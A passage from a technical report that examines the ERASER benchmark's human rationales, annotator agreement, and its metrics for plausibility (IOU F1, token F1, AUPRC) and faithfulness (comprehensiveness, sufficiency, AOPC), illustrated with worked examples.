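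The time this took helps explain why the new rationales cover only part of the data. Marking all of BoolQ's 2,817 test questions three times would have taken nearly 3,000 hours at the same speed, and probably longer, because the 199 documents had only 800 to 1,500 tokens, less than half the length of the average BoolQ article. The sample therefore leaves out the long articles, in which a reader is most likely to miss something.

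The Evidence Inference figures are inconsistent. The description of the annotation gives 125 documents with exhaustive rationales, but the detailed breakdown lists 81 in the validation set and 106 in the test set.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of tokens that two readers treat alike, but this is misleading when rationales are short. If two readers each mark 10 tokens of a 1,000-token document and have none in common, they still agree on 98% of the tokens, because both left those unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

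κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had marked as many tokens as they did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the 1,000-token example it is slightly below 0.

Suppose two readers annotate the 17-token film review from the start of this report. One marks "the cast is superb", and the other marks both that phrase and "I laughed until the credits rolled". They agree on 11 of the 17 tokens, so pₒ is 0.65. They mark 4 and 10 tokens, so pₑ is (4/17 × 10/17) + (13/17 × 7/17), or 0.45. Kappa is therefore 0.35, even though the second reader marked everything the first one did.

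### The agreement figures

DeYoung and colleagues report the following agreement. The number after each ± is presumably the standard deviation across documents.

| Dataset | Kappa | Documents | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 ± 0.196 | 24 | The team with the existing rationales |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 ± 0.162 | 9,807 | Each of three workers with their majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 ± 0.268 | 99 | The team with the existing rationales |
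| Movie Reviews | 0.712 ± 0.135 | 96 | Each of two readers with their majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 ± 0.308 | 100 | The team with the existing rationales |
| BoolQ | 0.618 ± 0.194 | 199 | Each of three workers with their majority |
| Evidence Inference | – | – | – |

"ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models" concludes that all the datasets have "substantial or better agreement". On a common scale for kappa, "substantial" begins at 0.61, so BoolQ and CoS-E only just qualify.

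Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one expert marked each report. DeYoung and colleagues expected such experts to agree closely, but did not test this. FEVER has the highest kappa, but it was calculated from 24 of more than 4,000 documents. FEVER's evidence also consists of whole sentences, so annotators could not disagree about where a phrase begins or ends.

For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the ERASER team marked the texts. They knew the task better than an ordinary reader, so they may have agreed more closely with the existing rationales. The Movie Reviews figure covers 96 reviews, although two readers marked each of the 200, according to the description of the annotation. DeYoung and colleagues do not explain the difference.

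The comparisons with a majority are a more serious problem, because each person's own marks help decide the majority. If three people each tossed a coin to decide whether to mark each token, each would still match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. If each marked a random tenth of the tokens, kappa would be about 0.26. The BoolQ and e-SNLI figures therefore overstate how well one worker agrees with another.

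With two readers, there is no majority when they disagree. In Movie Reviews, the readers' average recall and precision against the "majority" were 0.989 and 0.693. This suggests that a token counted as part of the majority only if both readers had marked it, since each reader's recall is then perfect unless the two have no tokens in common. For the 17-token review, this method gives the first reader a kappa of 1 and the second 0.35, an average of 0.68, while the kappa between the two readers is 0.35.

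Studies that compared people directly found lower agreement on film reviews. In *Explaining Why* (2022), Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues asked 332 people to label the same ten reviews and mark the words that supported their labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and works with any number of people, was close to 1 for the labels but around 0.3 for the rationales. A few words, such as "worst" in one negative review, were marked by nearly everyone, but many others were marked by only some participants. In the survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (2024), Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that agreement on rationales is often low, though usually better than chance.

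*LiTEx* (2025) describes a test in which two new annotators highlighted 201 e-SNLI items. It measures agreement by intersection over union, the amount of text both people marked divided by the amount at least one of them marked. The new annotators scored 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original highlights. Because they had seen the original written explanation and only had to mark the words that supported it, the difference comes from how people select words, not from their reasons for the label.

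### Careless workers

Chiang and Lee tested how much the choice of workers affects the highlights. They took 100 CoS-E questions and 100 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film-review excerpts labeled positive or negative. All the items had correct and unambiguous labels. Three Mechanical Turk workers, paid 8 cents an item, saw each item with its correct answer and marked the important words.

In the first experiment, Chiang and Lee varied the approval rate they required of workers, meaning the share of a worker's past tasks that employers had accepted. They warned workers that they would reject any answer with no marked words. Even so, about 17% of the answers on CoS-E had no marked words when the required rate was above 80%, compared with about 1.7% when it was above 95%.

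Stricter requirements eliminated empty answers, but even in the strictest group, some workers marked only the first word or chose words at random, mostly punctuation and words like "the". Some workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, which it awards for consistently good work, also kept submitting poor answers. Chiang and Lee therefore used ten trial tasks to pick workers by hand for their other experiments.

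This gives some reason to doubt BoolQ's new rationales, because the main safeguards DeYoung and colleagues reported for them were the workers' approval rates and numbers of accepted tasks. Taking the majority of three workers reduces the effect of one careless worker, but not of two.

Some researchers avoid crowd workers for this reason or for practical ones. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) abandoned a crowdsourcing website after several attempts because workers had trouble opening the right link and understanding the task. Two students and one of the authors marked the 104 samples instead.

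### Instructions and interfaces

Chiang and Lee used the hand-picked workers to compare seven sets of instructions on the same items. Four were vague, asking for the "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two combined a vague instruction with example annotations, one showing single words and the other longer phrases. The last was precise, telling workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

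| Instruction | Share of words marked, SST-2 | Share of words marked, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Four vague wordings | 29–38% | 30–43% |
| Examples with single words | 36% | 33% |
| Examples with longer phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% |

The removal test gave the shortest rationales on both datasets, and the workers who used it marked the fewest words like "the". On SST-2, it also led to the highest agreement between workers, while examples did not improve agreement. Most of these agreement findings did not hold on CoS-E, where workers agreed fairly well whatever the instructions. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because CoS-E's questions are shorter and common sense varies less between people than opinions about films.

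Sullivan and colleagues seem to disagree, because the typical share of words marked did not differ significantly between their six sets of instructions, even though one asked for "ALL" the words and phrases that suggested the label. However, none of the six used the removal test, and Chiang and Lee also found no consistent pattern among their vague wordings. Both results fit the view that small changes in vague instructions matter little and that a precise definition matters more.

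The interface had a larger effect in Sullivan and colleagues' study. When participants could drag the mouse across several words, the median participant marked 14.2% of the text. When they had to click each word, the median fell to 5.7%, and to 4.5% if the instructions also asked for "words" rather than "words and phrases". In the negative review, half of the 18 people who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen", compared with one of the 18 who had to click and were asked for "words".

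These results make it harder to interpret the film reviews in ERASER. The exhaustive marks in the validation set cover more than twice as much of the text as the original ones. The new readers may have found more evidence, or they may have marked longer passages because of a different interface or a different idea of how much context to include. DeYoung and colleagues did not publish the detailed instructions for any of their three annotation efforts, so nobody can separate these causes. According to Chiang and Lee, the papers behind the other four datasets give the instructions but omit the workers' pay and qualifications.

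### How the instructions change a method's score

Chiang and Lee then tested whether the choice of instructions affects which explanation method agrees best with people. They trained a BERT classifier on SST-2 and applied five methods that give each word an importance score:

- Gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector.
- Smooth Gradient averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise.
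- Integrated Gradient adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.
- Occlusion hides the word and measures the change in the output.
- LIME deletes random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the results.

For each sentence, they kept as many of the top words as people had marked on average, computed kappa with each of the three human rationales and used the highest. Two of the seven sets of instructions gave these averages:

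| Method | Removal test | Examples with longer phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradient | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Smooth Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated Gradient is the best method under the removal test but is clearly behind the other two gradient methods when workers saw examples with longer phrases. The classifier and the sentences are the same in both columns, so the ranking changes because of the human marks and the number of words Chiang and Lee kept based on them. Occlusion also works by removing words, but it was not competitive under the removal test.

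The differences are small for a test on 100 sentences, and the ranking was more stable on CoS-E. Gradient and Smooth Gradient scored between 0.55 and 0.61 there under all seven sets of instructions, and no other method exceeded 0.36. The classifier answered only 48.5% of CoS-E's development questions correctly, which Chiang and Lee suggest may have made its decisions harder to explain. Human rationales depend partly on the instructions annotators receive, and on some data the instructions can decide which of two methods scores higher. If one method agrees with ERASER's rationales slightly more than another does, that is weak evidence that people in general would find its explanations more convincing.

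### Differences between groups of people

Human rationales also depend on who annotates. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected rationales from 744 people for CoS-E and two sentiment datasets. They divided the participants into six groups by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white), and one person from each group marked each item. Participants chose their own labels, because people tend to make mistakes when explaining other people's choices.

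All six people chose the same answer for only 161 of the 500 CoS-E questions. Even then, they often marked different words. For example, one question asks where people would stand in a line outside, and the agreed answer is "bus depot". One person might mark "people standing" and another "a line outside".

Jakobsen and colleagues found lower agreement on CoS-E than on one of the sentiment datasets, whereas Chiang and Lee had found higher agreement on CoS-E than on SST-2. Chiang and Lee had shown workers the correct answer and left out ambiguous questions, which probably made agreement easier. Jakobsen and colleagues also used the removal test for CoS-E, but their participants marked 33% of the words on average, compared with 20% in Chiang and Lee's experiment. The same wording can therefore produce rationales of quite different lengths when the workers and procedures differ.

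On the sentiment datasets, the marks of younger Black participants matched those of other groups least. Jakobsen and colleagues also compared people's marks with the explanations of 16 language models, which generally matched older participants better than younger ones. CoS-E showed no large differences of this kind. Only one person per group marked each item, so some of the differences may reflect individuals rather than groups, but each group's results combine at least 26 people per dataset.

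If such differences are stable, averaging them loses information. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats the way each annotator explains a label as behaviour that a model can learn. Sullivan and colleagues likewise recommend methods that learn from the distribution of annotators' marks. ERASER's main evidence field stores marked spans but not the share of annotators who chose each word, so a word that every annotator marked counts the same as one that only a slim majority marked.

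## How ERASER scores agreement with human rationales

DeYoung and colleagues score agreement in three ways. If a model marks each token as either in or out of the rationale (a hard selection), they calculate F1 over spans (IOU F1) and over tokens (token F1). If it gives every token an importance score instead, they use AUPRC, which measures how highly the model ranks the tokens that humans marked.

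### Matching spans

The simplest rule, exact matching, credits a model only when its span is identical to a human one. DeYoung and colleagues considered this too harsh, because a one-token difference breaks the match but usually leaves the meaning intact. If a person marks "the cast is superb" in a film review and the model marks "cast is superb", exact matching gives the model no credit.

They chose intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision, where it shows how well a predicted box around an object fits the true one. For two spans of text, it is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. The two film-review spans share three tokens and together cover four, so their IOU is 0.75. A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with any human span is more than 0.5. Precision is then the share of predicted spans that match, and recall is the share of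 human spans that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human rationale is tokens 10 to 19 of a document, and a model marks tokens 12 to 21 and tokens 40 to 44. The first predicted span shares 8 tokens with the human span, and together they cover 12, so the IOU is 8/12, or 0.67, and the span counts as a match. The second does not overlap the human span, so it does not count. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, which gives an IOU F1 of 0.67. This equals the first span's IOU only by coincidence. Without the second span, IOU F1 would be 1.

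DeYoung and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.5, but this threshold makes the pairing of spans unambiguous, provided that the spans within each rationale don't overlap. If two spans share more than half of the tokens they cover together, they also share more than half of each span, so no span can match more than one span in the other rationale.

If a program counted an IOU of exactly 0.5 as a match, one model span could match two human spans. For example, if a model marks tokens 10 to 19 and a person marked 10 to 14 and 15 to 19 as separate pieces, the model's span has an IOU of 0.5 with each piece. The exact rule matters most in e-SNLI, where the average highlight is shorter than two words. A model that marks one word of a two-word highlight has an IOU of exactly 0.5 and gets no credit under the published definition.

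### Counting tokens

Token F1 measures the overlap in tokens, regardless of where spans begin and end. In the same example, the model marked 15 tokens and the human rationale has 10, with 8 tokens in both. Token precision is 8/15, recall is 8/10 and token F1 is 0.64.

The two scores are close here, but they can differ widely. This table gives both for several selections, assuming a document of 100 tokens and the same human rationale, tokens 10 to 19:

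| Tokens the model marks | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–21 and 40–44 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 12–21 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 16–25 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 10–13 and 16–19 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| All 100 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The predicted span, tokens 16 to 25, shares 4 tokens with the human span, and the two together cover 16. Their IOU of 0.25 is below the 0.5 threshold for a match, but token F1 still gives partial credit. Near the threshold, shifting a span by one token can remove all credit under IOU matching. If both spans are ten tokens long, a prediction that starts three tokens late has an IOU of 7/13 and scores 1, while one that starts four tokens late has an IOU of 6/14 and scores 0.

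In the fourth row, the model marked eight of the ten tokens and nothing else, skipping two in the middle. This leaves two spans with an IOU of 0.4 each, so IOU F1 is 0. IOU F1 therefore gives low scores to models that pick scattered words, even when most of the words are right. This probably explains why one baseline on the film reviews has a token F1 of 0.322 but an IOU F1 of only 0.012.

Token F1 has a different weakness, because a model can score fairly well by marking too much text. Marking everything gives perfect recall, and precision then equals the share of the text in the human rationale. Based on the average share in each dataset, this would give a token F1 of about 0.03 on Evidence Inference but about 0.42 on CoS-E. On film reviews with exhaustive rationales it would give about 0.32, and none of the hard-selection baselines there scored above 0.322. DeYoung and colleagues do not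 report a baseline that marks everything, so a reader who sees only the published scores could mistake 0.32 for partial success.

### Scoring a ranking

Calculating either F1 score for a soft method requires choosing how many of the top-scoring tokens count as its rationale. *ferret* (2022), the paper on the ferret library, cites this dependence on a single threshold as the reason to include AUPRC as well. AUPRC combines the precision and recall at every threshold, from one that selects only the highest-scoring token to one that selects the whole text.

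The human rationale in the film review is "the cast is superb". Suppose a model's six highest-scoring tokens are, in order, "superb", "laughed", "cast", "is", "drags" and the "the" before "cast".

| Tokens kept | Token added | In the human rationale | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | laughed | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | cast | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | is | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
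| 5 | drags | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | the | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, writes the area as a sum over the steps:

AUPRC = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at step n. Only the steps that add a human-marked token raise recall, so the score is 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.67), or 0.77. ferret joins the precision-recall points with straight lines and measures the area underneath, which gives 0.73 for the same ranking, so two tools can report slightly different values under the same name.

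A larger problem for comparisons is that chance performance varies between datasets. A random ranking has an AUPRC near the share of tokens that people marked, or somewhat higher when texts are short. DeYoung and colleagues report random scores of 0.014 on the trial reports in Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E. They do not explain why chance is so high on CoS-E, where people marked only 27% of the text on average. The calculation may cover only the question, in which around half the words are marked. An AUPRC of 0.5 is far above chance on Evidence Inference and below chance on CoS-E, so each score should be reported with its random baseline.

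AUPRC can also rank models differently from the F1 scores. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained BERT classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts in which three people marked the words behind each judgement. The version trained on words that a majority had marked had a higher AUPRC than the version trained on words that anyone had marked (0.745 against 0.239), but a lower IOU F1 (0.141 against 0.495). Muscato and colleagues also point out that the F1 scores give no credit for different words with the same meaning. AUPRC has the same fault because it also compares tokens by position.

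### Averaging over records

A dataset needs one score for thousands of records, and ERASER's released code calculates it in two ways. ferret reproduces this part of the code for token F1:

- The macro average calculates precision, recall and F1 for each record separately, then takes the mean of each.
- The micro average adds up the counts of shared, human-marked and model-marked tokens over all records, then calculates one precision, recall and F1 from the totals.

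Suppose the person and the model each mark 10 tokens in one record and share 8, for an F1 of 0.8. In another, each marks 100 tokens and they share 10, for an F1 of 0.1. The macro average is 0.45, but the micro average is 18/110, or 0.16, because the second record contributes most of the tokens. ferret uses the macro average by default. DeYoung and colleagues do not specify which average they use for their rationale scores.

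Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for individual records, so it cannot be recalculated from macro precision and macro recall. For a single record, F1 lies between precision and recall. But in DeYoung and colleagues' figures for human agreement on BoolQ, mean F1 is 0.617, lower than both mean precision (0.647) and mean recall (0.726). This happens when some annotators have high precision and low recall on a document, while others have low precision and high recall.

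Macro averaging gives every record equal weight. In MultiRC, each proposed answer is a record, so a question with eight answers counts twice as much as a question with four.

ferret's IOU, which covers the whole text, has no 0.5 threshold and produces no F1 score. For the model that marked tokens 12 to 21 and 40 to 44, this IOU is 8/17, or 0.47, compared with ERASER's IOU F1 of 0.67. ferret's version also adds little to token F1, because on any one record the two are linked by a formula:

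token F1 = 2 · IOU / (1 + IOU)

If one selection scores higher than another on ferret's IOU, it also scores higher on token F1. By contrast, *EvalxNLP* (2025), a newer toolkit for comparing explanation methods, follows ERASER in counting a span only if it overlaps by more than 50%.

### Incomplete human rationales

The model that marked tokens 12 to 21 and 40 to 44 shows how much an incomplete human rationale can distort the scores. Suppose that a second annotator, with instructions to mark everything, marks tokens 10 to 19, 40 to 44 and 60 to 74. The model's selection has not changed, but its scores have:

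| Score | Partial human rationale | Exhaustive human rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Token precision | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Token recall | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Token F1 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| IOU F1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Scoring against the partial rationale made precision too low and recall too high. These errors partly cancel in token F1, so the score can look plausible despite them. IOU F1 changes in the opposite direction because both of the model's spans now match.

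### Overlap and reliance

Even a perfect overlap score measures plausibility, not faithfulness. In *ICE*, a preprint on testing explanations, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) checked whether the two are correlated. They ran GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B on e-SNLI and scored the input tokens by attention and by gradient.

For each sentence pair, one study took the top 20% of tokens and calculated their intersection over union (IOU) with the human highlights. It also calculated a win rate, which estimates faithfulness by counting how often these tokens preserved the model's prediction better than an equal number of random tokens. Across the six combinations of model and scoring method, the linear correlation between IOU and win rate ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, and none of the correlations differed significantly from 0.

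Each combination had only 351 to 493 sentence pairs. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that about 400 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so they can't rule out a weaker one. The GPT-2 result is less informative than the others because, in their separate test of prompts, GPT-2 labeled only 31 to 34% of e-SNLI pairs correctly. That is no better than guessing, so its reasons had little chance of resembling a person's. The correlation also compares sentence pairs within one method, so methods that agree better with people overall could still be more faithful overall. The result is still good evidence that overlap on a given input can't replace a faithfulness test.

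Defenders of overlap scores can accept all this and still argue that agreement with people is worth measuring for its own sake. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) says that similarity to human rationales may be desirable, depending on the use, even where it does not perfectly fit the network's reasoning. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, say that rationales are often most useful when they resemble human ones. Their classifier therefore spreads each word's importance to its neighbours, so that it highlights longer stretches of text, as people tend to do.

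The reply is convincing when the user has to judge the evidence. A doctor checking a classifier's reading of a trial report needs the sentence that states the result. A highlight that leads her to it saves time even if the classifier used something else, and if the label is wrong, the sentence lets her see that. Longer highlights help here because they are easier to read than scattered words. But none of this helps her decide whether to trust the classifier on reports she won't check. For that she needs to know what the classifier relied on, and a word highlighted only because the next word matters could mislead her.

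## How ERASER scores faithfulness: comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how the probability a classifier assigns to its answer changes when part of the input is removed. If the classifier relied on the rationale, that probability should fall a lot when the rationale is removed and hardly at all when only the rationale is kept.

### The two formulas

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

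sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the full text, r is the rationale, x∖r is the text without the rationale, and m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model m assigns to label j given x. Label j is the model's prediction from the full text. It stays the same in every run, even if the model would predict another label from the shortened text.

Suppose a classifier labels the 17-token film review positive with probability 0.90, and its rationale is "the cast is superb". The probability is 0.60 without those words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

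High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good results. Sufficiency measures how far the predicted probability falls when the model is given only the rationale, so lower is better. The name can be misleading, since a sufficiency of 0.80 sounds excellent but means that the probability fell by 0.80.

Neither formula uses the correct label, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency, unlike the overlap scores, also work for wrong predictions, such as a prediction of "negative" based on "The opening drags".

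The two scores together say more than either does alone:

| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low (good) | The model needed the marked words and little else |
| Low | Low (good) | The marked words are enough, but other words support the same label |
| High | High (poor) | The marked words matter only in combination with unmarked ones |
| Low | High (poor) | The marked words had little to do with the prediction |

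The claim that Marrow Lake has never frozen belongs in the second row, because either of two sentences is enough to refute it. A model that marks only "not" in "not a good film" would fit the third row. Removing "not" reverses the meaning, but "not" alone doesn't describe the film. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) uses "necessity" as another name for comprehensiveness, which fits the lake example because neither sentence is necessary while the other remains.

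### Negative scores

If the model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, each score must lie between −0.10 and 0.90. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the supposed rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. This would happen if a method marked "The opening drags" as the reason for a positive label, because removing those words makes the text more positive.

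A negative sufficiency score is less suspicious. The model might assign a probability of 0.96 to "The cast is superb" alone but 0.90 to the full review, because the full review also complains about the opening. The score is then 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06.

Later work disagrees on whether a sufficiency score of −0.06 is better than 0. The code of ferret marks sufficiency as lower-is-better and allows values down to −1, but lists 0 as the best value. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) treats the lowest possible score as the best. Treating 0 as best fits the idea that a rationale should reproduce the model's original confidence, while treating the lowest score as best rewards a rationale for leaving out whatever lowered that confidence.

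### Where the two ideas came from

DeYoung and colleagues credit the idea of deleting the rationale to Zaidan and colleagues' contrast examples. ERASER deletes the model's rationale rather than an annotator's, and it doesn't require the model's predicted probability to fall by a set margin.

The names of the scores come from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), who set out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* what a good rationale should satisfy. They write X for the text, R for the rationale, Rᶜ for the rest of the text and Y for the label:

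- Sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X). The rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does.
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label, and h is a fixed margin. The rest of the text must leave a reader clearly less certain than the rationale does.
- Compactness: the rationale has few words, in few separate stretches.

They included the second condition mainly to rule out what Jacovi and Goldberg later called a Trojan explanation, such as marking the first word for one label and the last word for the other. Such a rationale is sufficient and compact, but it leaves all the real evidence in the rest of the text, so Rᶜ still predicts the label and the second condition fails.

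Yu and colleagues enforced this condition during training with a third network, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is rewarded when that network predicts badly. Their paper illustrates the failure they wanted to prevent with one hand-picked example, a negative review of a beer's appearance that begins "really cloudy, lots of sediment". A selector that knew the predicted label but was trained without the third network chose ". looks", "no" and "no". With the third network, it chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

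The conditions of Yu and colleagues describe how much information a piece of text holds about the label, and their third network learns to predict the label from the leftover words. ERASER's scores are simpler, because DeYoung and colleagues just run the existing classifier once on the leftover words of one record. This needs no extra training, but the classifier may never have seen texts with words missing, and most later criticism of the scores starts from that problem.

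### Choosing the length of a rationale

The formulas assume that each token is either in the rationale or out of it. For soft methods, DeYoung and colleagues therefore keep the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset.

Rationale length must be fixed because longer rationales have an advantage on both scores. A method that marked the whole text would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, and its comprehensiveness would be measured by comparing the full text with an empty one. Human rationales provide a suitable length for each task. People marked about 9% of the training text in Movie Reviews, so a method would keep about 72 tokens of an average review. For the trial reports in Evidence Inference, the share is 1.3%.

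Setting k from the average length of human rationales makes a faithfulness score depend slightly on the annotators, even though the score never compares the model's words with theirs. In the validation reviews with exhaustive marks, rationales cover 19% of the text, so using those reviews would double k. The average length can also be read as either a number of tokens or a share of the text. BoolQ's average rationale has 110 tokens, but its average share of the article, 6.6%, would be about 238 tokens in an article of average length.

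In the 2019 preprint, DeYoung and colleagues called this use of a threshold "rather ad-hoc" and warned that another length could give quite different results. They considered plotting the scores over many lengths but were put off by the computation required. They also noted that such curves might not fall steadily, since removing more words can make a model more confident again. In the final paper, they compromised by averaging the scores over a few fixed lengths.

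### Averaging over five lengths

ERASER removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. Using percentages makes the removals comparable between a 16-token sentence and a 4,761-token trial report. The average is called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". It follows a method that Samek and co-workers used for image classifiers, in which they removed regions of an image in order of importance and measured the change in the output.

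Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, and the probability falls as more tokens go:

| Top tokens removed | Probability | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The falls add up to 1.37, and a plain mean gives 1.37/5, or 0.274. The formula that DeYoung and colleagues print gives a different number:

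AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ], summed from k = 0 to |B|

|B| is the number of lengths, which is five, and rₖ contains the tokens removed at length k. The sum starts at k = 0, where nothing has been removed and the fall is 0. There are therefore six terms, and the result is 1.37/6, or 0.228. ferret uses the plain mean.

The divisor does not affect which of two methods scores higher, as long as both use the same one. Multiplying a result from the printed formula by 1.2 gives the plain mean. A score of 0.24 from that formula therefore corresponds to a mean of 0.288, which is higher than a score of 0.27 from a program that reports the plain mean.

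Neither version is strictly the area over the curve, because the lengths are unevenly spaced but count equally. Three of the five lengths are 10% or less, so the score favours methods that rank the most influential tokens first. If straight lines joined the points in the example, the average fall between 0% and 50% would be 0.39, because the range from 20% to 50% would count most.

On short texts, some of the lengths coincide. In the 17-token film review, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so a program that rounds up would use lengths of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 9 tokens. Because ferret skips a length that selects the same tokens as the one before, it would average four values instead of five. If the falls for the four distinct lengths are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60, ferret's method gives 0.29, while counting the first value twice gives 0.24. Such differences matter most for e-SNLI and CoS-E, which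 have the shortest texts.

### The same average for sufficiency

For sufficiency, the model receives only the top tokens at each length. Suppose the classifier from the last example gives these results:

| Top tokens kept | Probability | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.91 | −0.01 |

The falls add up to 0.64, so the plain mean is 0.128. Most of the total comes from the two shortest lengths, where the model has very little text.

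DeYoung and colleagues say that the average works in a similar way for sufficiency, but at k = 0 the model gets an empty text, so the fall in probability is large, whereas for comprehensiveness it is 0. If the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.50 on an empty text, the fall is 0.40 and the printed formula gives 1.04/6, or 0.173. If a program sets that term to 0, the result is 0.107. The plain mean avoids this ambiguity.

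Sufficiency keeps the top tokens and removes the rest, so like comprehensiveness it measures the effect of removing text, but starting from the bottom of the ranking. *Normalized AOPC* points out that, as a result, the token order with the best possible sufficiency has the worst possible comprehensiveness when both use the same removal procedure. To do well on both, a ranking has to put the tokens whose removal most hurts the prediction at the top and harmless ones at the bottom.

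The scores of 0.274 and 0.128 are hard to interpret by themselves, because a classifier that relies on most of its input will lose confidence whichever words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also score random rankings with the same classifier and average the results over ten runs. If random removal gave a comprehensiveness of 0.25, the method in the example would barely be better than chance.

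### The alternatives in 2019

Researchers had already tested importance scores by deletion in other ways. DeYoung and colleagues chose theirs partly because it was cheap.

One alternative, attributed to Jain and Wallace, is leave-one-out correlation. A program removes one token at a time, records the change in probability, and checks how closely the explanation's ranking of the tokens matches their ranking by that change. ferret, which offers this test alongside ERASER's scores, compares the rankings using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of token pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

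The test needs one run of the model for every token, plus one for the full text. An average trial report would take 4,762 runs, compared with 11 for ERASER's two scores together. Over the 959 test prompts of Evidence Inference, that is about 4.6 million runs against about 10,500. A 28-token CoS-E question would take only 29 runs against 11, so the number of runs is a weak argument against the test on datasets with short texts.

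Leave-one-out correlation also handles repeated evidence badly. If a review praises the cast in two places, removing either passage alone may change nothing, so both appear unimportant. ERASER removes groups of tokens, and its larger groups can include both passages.

Serrano and Smith instead counted how many of the most important tokens they had to erase before the prediction changed. A better ranking should take fewer deletions. In the comprehensiveness example, a classifier with two labels would switch after somewhere between 20% and 50% of the tokens were erased, which is 155 to 387 tokens in an average film review. Finding the exact point requires running the model after each deletion, because the probability may fall below one half and rise again between the deletions a program skips. The count is easy to understand, but it ignores how far confidence fell before the switch, such as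 a fall from 0.99 to 0.55.

The third alternative is ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. DeYoung and colleagues describe AOPC as similar in concept, except that ROAR retrains the model for each fraction of the input removed. Testing five lengths therefore requires five new models for each explanation method on each dataset, and another five to measure sufficiency in the same way. The advantage of retraining is that each new model has learned from texts with gaps. But a retrained model may find clues that the original never used, so its accuracy shows how much useful information remains in the text. That is close to what Yu and colleagues wanted to know, but a user who wants an explanation of a particular classifier needs to know what that classifier used.

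### Why hard-selection models have no faithfulness scores

The two formulas suit hard selection better than soft selection because they require a rationale with clear boundaries. But DeYoung and colleagues report the scores only for soft-selection methods, because they regard hard-selection models as faithful by construction, provided that the selector and the predictor do not share parameters.

The scores would also be hard to interpret for these models. The predictor already sees only the rationale, so its output would not change when it was given the rationale alone, and sufficiency would always be 0. To compute comprehensiveness, the selector would have to choose again from the remaining text. In the lake example, it might first select the sentence about 1963 and then, with that removed, the one about the skaters. The probability of "refuted" would hardly change, so the model would score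 badly even though its original answer had depended entirely on the sentence about 1963.

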